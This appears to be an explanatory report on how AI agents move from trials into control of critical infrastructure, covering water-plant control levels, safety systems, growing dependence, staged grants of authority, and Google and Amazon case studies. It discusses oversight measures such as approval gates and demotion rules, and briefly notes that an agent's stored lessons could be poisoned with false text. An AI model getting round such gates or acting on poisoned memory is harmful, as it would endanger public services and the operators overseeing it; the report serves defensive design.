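# How autonomous AI agents move from trials into critical infrastructure, and the risks of that move

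## Critical infrastructure, its control systems and AI agents

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or security, such as electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Operators already automate much of the work of running these systems, and some now give part of it to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. An agent usually starts in a trial, where little depends on it and it cannot change anything important, but it may later move beyond the trial.

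United States law defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause, while European Union law defines it by its role in providing essential services. The US definition comes from a 2001 statute, still in force according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy or public health and safety. Federal agencies divide critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transportation, communications, financial services, information technology, healthcare, food, chemicals and dams. Private companies own much of it. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers any asset, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. Read literally, this includes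 software once the service can no longer run without it, whatever the operator called the software during its trial.

### Why a fault here differs from a fault in an office

All sixteen sectors use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, though some use far more of it than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares OT with ordinary business IT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

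The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a value, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump, applies the correction, and the loop starts again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. An office network tolerates delay, but in a control loop a late correction can be as bad as a wrong one.

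Office staff can reboot a machine that misbehaves, but restarting a control system can interrupt a continuous industrial process, so operators must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. They also keep OT equipment for ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for IT, sometimes on operating systems that the maker no longer patches. The main risk in an office is delayed business, while NIST's list of risks for OT includes loss of life, wrecked equipment and damage to the environment.

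A 2019 accident in Sandy, Utah, which involved no AI, shows how small the first fault in a serious incident can be. In February of that year, a pump fed 14 gallons of concentrated fluoride acid into the city's drinking water. A sample held 151.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, against a legal limit of 4, according to KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations*. KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* put the number of people with symptoms such as vomiting and headaches at 239. Officials first blamed a power cut, but investigators later found two main causes, the Associated Press (2020) reported. The flow switch meant as a safeguard was defective, and someone had put the pump into manual mode during a computer hardware upgrade, which is a routine IT job. The visual alert for an alarm was also missing, for reasons the city could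 not explain, according to the Deseret News.

### A water treatment plant, level by level

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992. It arranges the site's functions in levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In *Excerpt #2* from his book on industrial cybersecurity, the automation engineer Steve Mustard points out that the levels classify functions rather than locations. A program that runs in a distant data centre still belongs to the level whose function it performs.

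The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working plant that researchers built for security experiments, and it makes up to five gallons of drinking water a minute, according to *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Water passes through intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, ultraviolet dechlorination and reverse osmosis, and a sixth stage washes the filters. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) reports that SWaT's builders divided its network along the lines of the Purdue model.

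The flow meters, chemical analysers, pumps and valves are at level 0. In the first stage, a flow meter measures the incoming raw water and sends the reading to a level 1 programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed instructions. Each stage has its own PLC. When the ultrafiltration membranes clog, a gauge registers the pressure difference across them, an alarm goes off and a backwash sequence begins without anyone having to decide.

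People first become involved at level 2, where a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) workstation connects all the PLCs to screens that operators can use to monitor the process and send commands and new set points. Level 3 serves the whole site and typically includes a historian, a server that stores sensor readings at regular intervals for engineers to study later. Levels 4 and 5 hold the email, documents and personnel records of the site and the company. In SANS's *ICS410 SCADA Reference Model*, a chart that the security training institute published in 2020, a guarded buffer zone separates level 3 from level 4, and level 4 should contain no system that can influence the physical process.

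Mustard concludes from this hierarchy that each level must be designed to carry on without the levels above it. The site must run without the business network, and the controllers must run without the operators' screens. The equipment must either operate safely without its controllers or shut down. An agent on the business network must therefore be able to stop without stopping the plant.

He also allows that business software may calculate better set points remotely, as long as the loop that holds the process to its set point stays local. This matters for agents because whoever can write the set point decides what value the PLC maintains, so an agent can have power over a pump without running on a PLC.

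### The safety instrumented system

Some plants also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which sits beside the controllers rather than above them and has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. When a measurement passes a limit that engineers set in advance, the SIS brings the equipment to a safe state. SANS places the SIS next to levels 0 and 1, behind an air gap or its own guarded boundary.

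Formally rated safety functions are usually found in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. Water utilities need fewer of them. Seqwater's *Process Control Standard* (2026) requires designers at the Australian utility to consider them for ammonia storage, fluoride dosing and dam gates, among other things, but most of the utility's control loops have no such rating.

The reason for keeping the SIS separate is partly arithmetic. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in HSE's *Control systems*, lets the designer of an ordinary control system claim a failure rate no better than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. Suppose that a protective system behind it fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the rate at which a failure gets past both is

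10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about once in 1,100 years. The multiplication holds only because of the independence. If the two systems share a power supply, a sensor or a piece of software, one fault can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the figure slides back towards eleven years. An agent with permission to change both systems would be a shared element of exactly this sort.

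Protection systems use trips and interlocks. A trip acts after the process has passed a limit. An interlock blocks a dangerous command beforehand, whether the command came from an operator or the control system. It should therefore block the same command from an agent, as long as engineers foresaw the hazard.

The mode of operation also affects which protections work. At Seqwater, the hardwired interlocks work in every mode, but the trips that run through the control system stop working when staff operate a device by hand in the field. The safety system and the control system are not always fully separate, and NIST describes newer designs in which they exchange data.

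### What an AI agent is

Like a PLC, an agent works in a loop, though a less rigid one. It takes in information about its surroundings, and the model chooses an action. The software around the model carries out that action by calling a tool, which might query a database, open a maintenance ticket or send a command to a server. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. The loop repeats until the model treats the goal as complete or something else stops it.

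*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes the parts of an AI agent. A model, typically a large language model (LLM), interprets the situation and chooses an action. The agent also has tools, outside data sources, a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and a planning procedure. Permissions determine what the tools can access, and the most important distinction is between read access and write access, which allows changes to a system. The agent's goal can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", and some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task.

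The clogged membranes at SWaT show how an agent differs from related systems. The PLC is fixed automation. It starts a backwash when the pressure difference reaches a set level, and an engineer can predict its behaviour from its program. A predictive model trained on past readings might warn days ahead that the membranes will clog, but it only raises the alert. A chatbot can explain the likely causes to an operator who asks, but the operator decides what to do next. An agent could query the historian, find that the trouble began when the chemical dosing changed, look up the maintenance records and order a part. With write access to the set points, it could also change the dosing. The agent may well contain the same language model as the chatbot, but it has different tools and permissions.

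The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It defines AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic of a programmable logic controller (PLC), but its recommendations focus on machine learning, language models and agents because these raise harder safety questions, including repeatability. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request does not always produce the same response. An engineer also cannot check such a system by reading its program, as one would with a PLC.

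### Which kinds of AI sit at which level

CISA and its partners also gave examples of AI for each level of the Purdue model. The table lists them next to the corresponding parts of a water plant.

| Purdue level | In a water treatment plant | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow meters, analysers, pumps, valves | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
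| 1: local controllers | A PLC for each stage | Small pre-trained predictive models in some modern controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA workstation and operators' screens | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
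| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, documents, personnel records | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of combined OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models thus belong mostly at levels 0 to 3, and language models and agents at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. Timing is part of the reason. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of OT, which matters most when the AI takes an active part in control. An agent that takes several seconds for each step is too slow for a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds, but it can plan next week's maintenance.

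The table shows only roughly what was typical in December 2025, because CISA mixed established uses with potential ones and gave no counts. CISA also expected equipment makers to release devices with AI for engineering and modifying control. Five months later, the ASD's ACSC group, which included CISA, wrote that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities".

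The Purdue model also fits some infrastructure poorly, because Williams's team designed it for industrial sites. In a bank's payment system or a cloud provider's server fleet, the computers that would count as "business networks" at a waterworks provide the service itself. An agent at level 4 of a water company may be separated by two guarded boundaries from anything that could hurt a customer, whereas the equivalent agent at a bank may be able to stop payments with a single command.

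An agent may not stay at its starting level, because the operator can come to depend on it more or give it more authority. Dependence grows as staff stop doing a task the old way and other systems begin to use the agent's output, until the operator can no longer switch the agent off without harming the service. Authority grows when the operator lets an agent that only read data make recommendations, then act with a person's approval, and then write to live systems on its own. Either can grow without the other. A forecasting agent that controls no equipment can become indispensable, while one with wide write access may still be easy to remove. The worst case is an agent with both, because a wrong action and switching the agent off would each do damage.

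## How optional software becomes something a service cannot run without

Operators usually come to depend on a piece of software without deciding to, through a series of smaller decisions that were each reasonable at the time. Eventually the service stops whenever the software does. This happened with other technologies long before AI agents.

A hypothetical water utility buys an agent to plan each day's pumping so that the storage tanks stay full enough and the electricity bill stays low. The agent cannot change the pump settings, so operators read its plan and enter the settings themselves.

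At first the agent runs beside the old method. In a planning office, for example, planners still draw up the schedule in a spreadsheet and compare it with the agent's. The agent is optional at this stage because staff can switch it off without anyone outside the office noticing. Many tools never get past this stage. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2025 MIT study in which 60% of organisations had evaluated generative AI tools built for businesses, but only 5% had brought one into production.

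Next the utility reorganises work around the agent. The planners stop drawing up their own schedule and only check the agent's. After a year of good plans, their manager moves one of them to another job, and now someone has to stay late when the agent goes down for an hour. The change shows up in rosters, written procedures and the share of plans that staff accept without edits.

Other departments and programs then begin to use the agent's output. The purchasing office buys electricity according to the pumping plan, and the maintenance software books repairs for hours when the plan leaves a pump idle. The utility can find these users in the access log, which records the accounts and programs that fetch the plan. If nobody reads the log, the utility will find them during the agent's next outage, when departments that the planners didn't know were using the plan complain.

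Meanwhile, the old method becomes harder to return to. The remaining planner retires, nobody adds the two newest districts to the spreadsheet, and the licence for its forecasting add-on lapses. The most useful thing to record is the last day on which the utility followed a pumping plan made by a person. It also helps to count the people on each shift who could still make one, and to check whether suppliers still sell the parts that the old method needs.

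By the end of this process, switching off the agent interrupts the water supply, even though the agent still has no write access. Nobody will approve a trial day without it. Managers schedule its maintenance weeks ahead, as they would for a pump, and incident reports list its failures as service failures.

Operators are at different points along this path. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes infrastructure companies using AI for dashboards that supplement SCADA screens, for managing electrical load in real time and, recently, for decision support from several agents at once. Banks are further along in fraud detection, where they have relied on AI for more than a decade, according to a 2024 Treasury Department report that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites.

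### A test of dependence

These signs show whether a tool is becoming essential, but an operator also needs to know whether the service could run without it today. A working test compares the time to harm with the time to restore. The time to harm runs from the tool's withdrawal until the first harm to customers or equipment. The time to restore is how long the operator needs to get a substitute working well enough to prevent that harm.

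margin = time to harm − time to restore

If the margin is negative, the service depends on the tool.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, similarly asks operators what would happen if an AI application disappeared overnight, perhaps because a market crash had ruined its vendor, and whether they could carry on by hand or with older systems. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial sites, but an operator can answer his question without buying anything.

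The table applies the test to the water utility. All the figures are invented.

| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Water stored above the minimum safe level | 12 million litres | 6 million litres |
| Rate at which tanks drain without a pumping plan | 1 million litres an hour | 1 million litres an hour |
| Time to harm | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to restore planning by hand | 3 hours | 24 hours |
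| Margin | +9 hours | −18 hours |

In the fourth year, the utility needs 6 hours to reach a retired planner, 14 to update the spreadsheet and 4 to check the result. The agent got no worse during those years. Its forecasts were so good that the utility saved money by keeping less water in reserve, which halved the time to harm.

Whether a service can run without a piece of software depends on how much service counts as enough. PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, recommended that the government define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. A water utility might settle for safe water at reduced pressure. It would then have more time before a software failure caused harm, and could use a simpler substitute for the software.

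Some services have little time to replace a failed system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations* (2026) warns that losing some of the systems behind public safety, healthcare and water could contribute to large numbers of deaths and injuries within 48 hours. A substitute that takes three days to set up would come too late. Until staff have rehearsed the switch, the time to restore service is only an estimate, and probably an optimistic one if it assumes the failure happens on a weekday.

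### Three earlier technologies

Utilities once deliberately kept their control systems off the internet. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), says they began connecting these systems gradually in the 1990s. According to the trade magazine CIOReview, linking industrial devices in this way is appealing because it improves reliability, redundancy and speed at low cost.

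The connections also let attackers in. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recounts a February 2024 CISA report that hackers linked to the Chinese government had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. The think tank also describes an Iranian attack in November 2023 that forced the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run its system manually, which it was still able to do. According to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), a British power plant reportedly shut down for four days after Iran-backed hackers broke in, although a grid can usually replace the output of a single plant.

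Satellite timing spread more quietly. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, and a cheap receiver can use their signals to tell the time to within a fraction of a microsecond. The US military declared the system fully operational in 1995. Mobile networks adopted it to keep neighbouring masts in step, which in many newer networks means staying within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference. Grid operators used it to compare the phase of the alternating current at distant points. At 60 hertz, a clock error of 26 microseconds shifts the measured angle by

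360° × 60 × 0.000026 ≈ 0.56°,

which uses up almost all the error that the usual measurement standard allows.

Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters built for navigation, was an older source of precise time in the United States. The Coast Guard began shutting it down in February 2010, which the government expected to save $190 million over five years. On 26 January 2016, a fault during the retirement of an old satellite caused part of the GPS fleet to broadcast time signals that were off by about 13 microseconds. The error lasted roughly half a day and set off alarms in telecom networks in several countries. Most of the networks kept working on local backup clocks, which stay accurate for hours or days depending on their quality. In 2018, Congress called for a new ground-based backup. By the withdrawal test, a long GPS outage would cause harm within hours or days, while a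 national replacement would take years to build.

OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts internet connections, shows how dependence can grow without anyone signing a contract. Volunteers started the project in 1998. Makers of servers, phones and network equipment built the library into their products, so many organisations used it without knowing. By 2014 it protected a large share of the world's secure websites, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money.

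A version of OpenSSL released in March 2012 failed to check the stated length of a message, so an attacker could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014. Netcraft, a British company that surveys the web, estimated that it affected about half a million trusted websites.

The Canada Revenue Agency took its online tax services down for several days in the middle of the filing season. It also postponed the filing deadline, so the services could stay down longer before the outage caused harm. Later that month, a group of technology companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

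### Whether AI adoption repeats the pattern

Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators are now adopting AI the way they adopted the internet, with the risks again growing faster than the safeguards. They consider the stakes higher this time because a faulty AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water, whereas a faulty model at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert. This comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, where an agent with enough authority could stop payments. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in or reverse course.

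The comparison with the internet is most useful as a warning against adding defences late. Utilities connected their equipment first and have been adding defences ever since, often to machines whose designers never expected an attacker. The comparison is less helpful for predicting what will go wrong, because most of the trouble with internet connections came from outsiders, while an AI agent can do damage without an attacker.

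AI also depends on the infrastructure that comes to rely on it, including power, water and telecoms, according to the Carnegie paper. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling, according to the American Security Project. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, while replacing a large transformer can take months or years. It adds that backup power does not help if something cuts the fibre links outside.

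A grid operator might test withdrawal by rehearsing a day without its agent and find that staff cope well. But in a real blackout, the power failure could also shut down the agent, just when staff had the most to do. The operator should therefore measure how long staff take to restore service under the conditions most likely to disable the agent.

The most practical claim in the Carnegie paper is that fixes become more expensive with time. It recommends that operators act while investment in AI is high, before changing course becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly". The history of satellite timing supports this claim, since the United States closed a working alternative and then had to consider building another. OpenSSL supports it only in part, because the companies that funded it late paid a small sum by their standards, and most of the cost came from the damage and the emergency repairs.

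In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with acting early. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot yet tell which changes it needs. By the time they can tell, it is hard to change. An operator that finalized its AI safeguards in 2023, when chatbots were the main concern, might have prepared for the wrong product. Keeping an old method in working order avoids much of this problem, because the method helps no matter why the agent fails.

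### The case for depending on better tools

Operators often come to depend on a tool because it works better than the method it replaced, which had failures of its own. Before satellite timing became common, the clocks on recorders at different power stations and substations often disagreed. This made it hard for investigators of the August 2003 blackout, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, to establish the order of events. Apple maintained its own encryption code instead of using OpenSSL, but in February 2014, weeks before Heartbleed, it had to repair a flaw that could let attackers intercept supposedly secure connections. Manual mode was one of the causes of the fluoride accident in Sandy, Utah.

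The evidence for AI is more limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast in 2024 that AI might give infrastructure operators more capable systems and better detection of cyberattacks. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figures come from a company that sells such monitoring, and the better-monitored organisations may also have been better run in other ways.

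An agent can be more reliable than the method it replaced and still leave customers worse off. Suppose that the invented water utility's spreadsheet method failed ten times a year for an hour each time, while the agent fails once in five years but for 24 hours. The spreadsheet method was down for 10 hours a year, and the agent is down for an average of 4.8. But the utility used to keep 12 hours of water in its tanks, so customers never noticed the one-hour failures. With only 6 hours in reserve now, the agent's 24-hour failure leaves them short of water for 18 hours.

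A fair comparison would also count any rare, serious mistakes by the planners, which could make the agent the better choice again. The utility could also avoid most of the trade-off by rehearsing manual planning until it took less than 6 hours. It would then get the agent's better average without the 18-hour shortage.

### Whether AI is itself critical infrastructure

If power and water companies cannot work without AI, the companies that supply it may count as critical infrastructure too. In June 2026, the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector, arguing that no federal agency is responsible for analysing their risks or leading the response to an attack on them. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to designate the whole AI industry as critical infrastructure, from chip makers and model developers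 to the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

The group used a four-part framework that CISA had proposed for judging new sectors. A candidate sector must be a coherent collection of systems with a common function, and disrupting it must cause the kind of debilitating harm that the 2001 statute describes. Existing rules must also fail to manage its risks, and it must be able to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

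The condition about disruption concerns dependence, but much of the group's evidence shows only that people use AI. The group cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but this doesn't show how long their agencies could manage without them. The group's argument that many sectors share a few models is stronger.

Two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, failed to win designation as critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no equivalent regulator and faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the objection to a space sector seems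 to fit AI fairly well, since the group itself stresses how deeply AI has spread into the other sectors.

Designated industries can get federal help, often free, including incident response and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to cover at least the most advanced models one day, but predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. He doubts the value of simply adding another sector when the existing sixteen are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

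CISA, which the campaigners want in charge, has resisted calling AI critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reported that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, described AI as derived from critical infrastructure, but called the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications, "probably critical". He wants the agency to concentrate on specific systems whose loss would do the most damage.

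That approach has a mixed record. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The Service also describes a different approach, which is to add redundancy and contingency plans until no single component matters so much. For an operator with an AI agent, that would mean improving the margin in the withdrawal test.

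Others would use the existing sectors. In testimony to Congress in April, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, treated data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill in June that would make CISA update the old cybersecurity plans for existing sectors. According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

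Some opponents object to designation on civil liberties grounds. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that it would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources told him that its main effect would be more surveillance of the industry's critics.

The practical obstacles remained in late 2026. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA was absent from the White House's new AI task force. GAO, Congress's audit office, had also recommended improvements to the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for assessing AI risks in the existing sectors. As of February 2026, the department expected to complete them by 31 March 2027.

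## How agents are given more authority, from reading data to changing systems

The water utility in the invented example came to depend on an agent that never controlled its pumps. An agent normally gets that control only if someone deliberately grants it. Careful operators grant permission in steps. They test the agent on old records, then let it advise staff, and let it change settings only after it has done well at those easier jobs.

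Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run networks and computer services, define each rung of this ladder by three sets. In simplified notation,

A = (R, W, G)

where R is the tools the agent can read with, W is the tools it can use to change something, and G is the gates it cannot get around, such as a policy check or a person's approval. Two agents can run the same model with the same tools and still have very different authority, because one of them has to wait for a signature.

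### The six rungs

Suppose the utility now wants its agent to set the pumps' flow rates. Engineers first replay last year's readings in order, and the agent plans each day as if that day were still to come. They can also include the worst days of the past decade. The agent works on a copy, so it can't affect the plant, and engineers check whether any of its plans would have broken a limit. But the records show only how the tanks responded to the planners' decisions. If the agent would have pumped less one morning, engineers need a simulation to estimate what would have happened next.

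In shadow mode, the agent reads live data and records what it would have done, but still doesn't act. Live data has problems that tidy archives often lack, such as late readings and dead sensors. Using it also prevents the agent from seeing information that wasn't yet available when it had to decide, which can happen in a replay if someone corrected the archived readings afterwards.

An agent that gives advice can affect the plant only through the people who act on it. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes this level of authority for agents that respond to computer outages. The agent can read monitoring data and the history of recent changes, and it posts a summary with its leading explanation. The main danger is a convincing but wrong explanation, so every claim needs a link that an engineer can check in under thirty seconds. The operator records how often staff follow the advice and how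 it turns out. This evidence becomes harder to interpret as staff come to trust the agent, because the record no longer shows what they would have done alone.

At the next level, the agent prepares an exact change and a person approves it. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal company LegalZoom, describes an agent that traces errors in customers' records, drafts a correction and posts it in a chat thread with Approve and Reject buttons. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that each request include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps taken so far. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The operator logs every decision, but a high approval rate in those logs may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

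An agent that works within fixed limits can make small changes without approval. The utility might let it set one pump's flow rate between 40 and 60 litres a second, at most twice an hour, and require approval for everything else. The operator can now see how the agent's unreviewed decisions affect the tanks.

At the highest level of authority, the agent can take any action its role permits without asking for approval first. Staff review its work afterwards through audits and alarms. The plant's trips and interlocks should still apply to it, as they do to human operators.

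| Rung | Grounds for moving up | Grounds for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Plans stay within limits, even on the worst recorded days | Engineers rework or abandon the agent |
| Shadow mode | Serious disagreements with staff are rare, and the agent usually turns out to be right | Live data exposes errors that the replay missed |
| Advice | Staff who check the advice find it sound, including during faults | Staff catch a dangerous recommendation |
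| Action after approval | Reviewers seldom edit or reject changes, and the changes work as predicted | An approved change does harm, or reviewers can't keep up |
| Action within fixed limits | Results stay good through every season and several equipment faults | The agent breaches a limit, or staff often override it |
| Action without approval | None; this is the top rung | The agent makes a serious error, or staff can't explain an action |

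### A rule for promotion and demotion

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and rolling it back after failures. An operator could turn that advice into a procedure like this one:

1. Choose one task. Write down which tools the agent may use, which values it may set, what results it must achieve and which errors count as serious.
2. Name a person who can promote or demote the agent. Neither the vendor nor the agent should have that power.
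3. Run the agent on its current rung until it has handled a set number of cases, including hard ones such as a heatwave or a burst main.
4. Score every decision, including those that staff rejected. Count serious errors separately, so that good routine work can't average them away.
5. If the agent passes, rehearse switching it off, then move it up one rung for that task only. Give the new permission an expiry date.
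6. After a serious error or a breached limit, move the agent down immediately and investigate afterwards.
7. After any significant change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the plant, repeat the replay and shadow mode before restoring the agent's rung.

The number in step 3 is hard to choose because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any trial of reasonable length. Step 6 works only if people can take the task back. The water utility in its fourth year has nobody left who can plan by hand in time, so it could not demote its agent without risking a shortage.

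Under step 7, an agent will never regain its earlier level of authority if the vendor changes the model every month and the tests take six weeks. The operator would need a contract with the right to keep one version of the model for as long as the tests remain valid.

Software can apply part of such a rule automatically. In a design from AWS, a scoring engine rates an agent's trustworthiness, and the agent's scores over time determine how much it may do unsupervised. Other components block dangerous actions before they run and update the score with the results of completed actions. The system can therefore reduce an agent's authority quickly, but a single score can mislead, since an agent that restarts 999 servers correctly and then shuts down a hospital's network still has a success rate of 99.9%.

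### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Google's data centres are a public example of AI moving from giving advice to direct control. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. Changing one machine's setting alters the best settings for the others, so engineers struggle to find the most efficient combination by hand.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described neural networks trained to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits. The engineers tested the system on a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. It cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the amount by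 which PUE exceeds the ideal value of 1, by 15%.

The second figure gives a better idea of the effect on the whole site. At a PUE of 1.12, roughly Google's average at the time, the overhead is 0.12. Cutting it by 15% gives

1 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 1.102,

which is about 1.6% less energy in total. That is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size.

Operators vetted these recommendations and carried them out, and learned from them, for example, that spreading the cooling load across more machines often saved energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that this work took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it manually. The burden of approving each recommendation was one reason the system was given more authority. Gamble and Gao don't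 say how many recommendations the operators had rejected, so an outsider can't tell how strong the safety case for that change was.

By August 2018, the system controlled cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of different combinations of actions. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The chosen settings then went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

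Other safeguards dealt with failure during operation. Software monitored the AI for violations and, if it found one, gradually switched the cooling to a neutral state to avoid jolting the equipment. The cloud system and the data centre stayed in constant contact. Operators could override the AI or leave AI control at any time, and the older rules then took over. Under the withdrawal test, Google had kept the time to restore short.

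When Google gave the system more authority, its engineers also restricted it to a narrower range of operating conditions than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. The improvement over the pre-AI baseline was 12% when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later. Over the same period, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the extra data, and planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured.

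The 30% saving from direct control compares energy per unit of cooling with past performance across several sites, while the earlier 40% saving from advice came from a test at a live data centre. The two figures therefore don't show that direct control saved less than advice. All the figures are Google's own.

Cooling was a good candidate for automation. The system could take five minutes to make a decision, sensors measured the result, and a tested fallback was available. It chose among numerical settings and did not have to read emails or tickets, which it might have misread. An agent built on a language model may have none of these advantages, so Google's success is better evidence for the value of the safeguards than for how much authority such an agent should have.

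### Cloud and IT operations

Bilal and colleagues searched for work published up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change configurations or run without a person in the loop. Companies' own accounts of their operations mostly fit this pattern.

At Amazon, an agent investigates alarms for the team that runs the system carrying user requests from Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to AI models in several regions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when one model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had ruled out the competing explanations, posted a diagnosis, and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer then made the decision.

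Each alarm opens a ticket, and a dispatcher program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks, each a set of instructions for one kind of situation, and loads the full text of the one that matches. It then queries logs and measurements, and links every claim it posts to the query behind it. In an earlier case, an alarm seemed to show that an entire model was short of capacity. The agent traced 96.5% of the errors to two of the isolated server groups that handled requests.

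Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the rest do other things, such as filing a ticket. The agent has read-only credentials for Amazon's cloud accounts, so it can't repair the fault it has found. The engineer still decides whether to escalate the problem or fix a bug. The agent can draft new playbooks, but people review them.

The 96.9% reflects how much reading the job requires, not how safe the agent is, because a single write can matter more than thousands of reads. Somarouthu also mentions hundreds of human corrections and thousands of completed runs, so the agent's mistakes were not rare. The team stores each correction and gives it to every later session. At one point, the software that captured these lessons accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson stored that way could have misled later investigations, even with no access to production systems.

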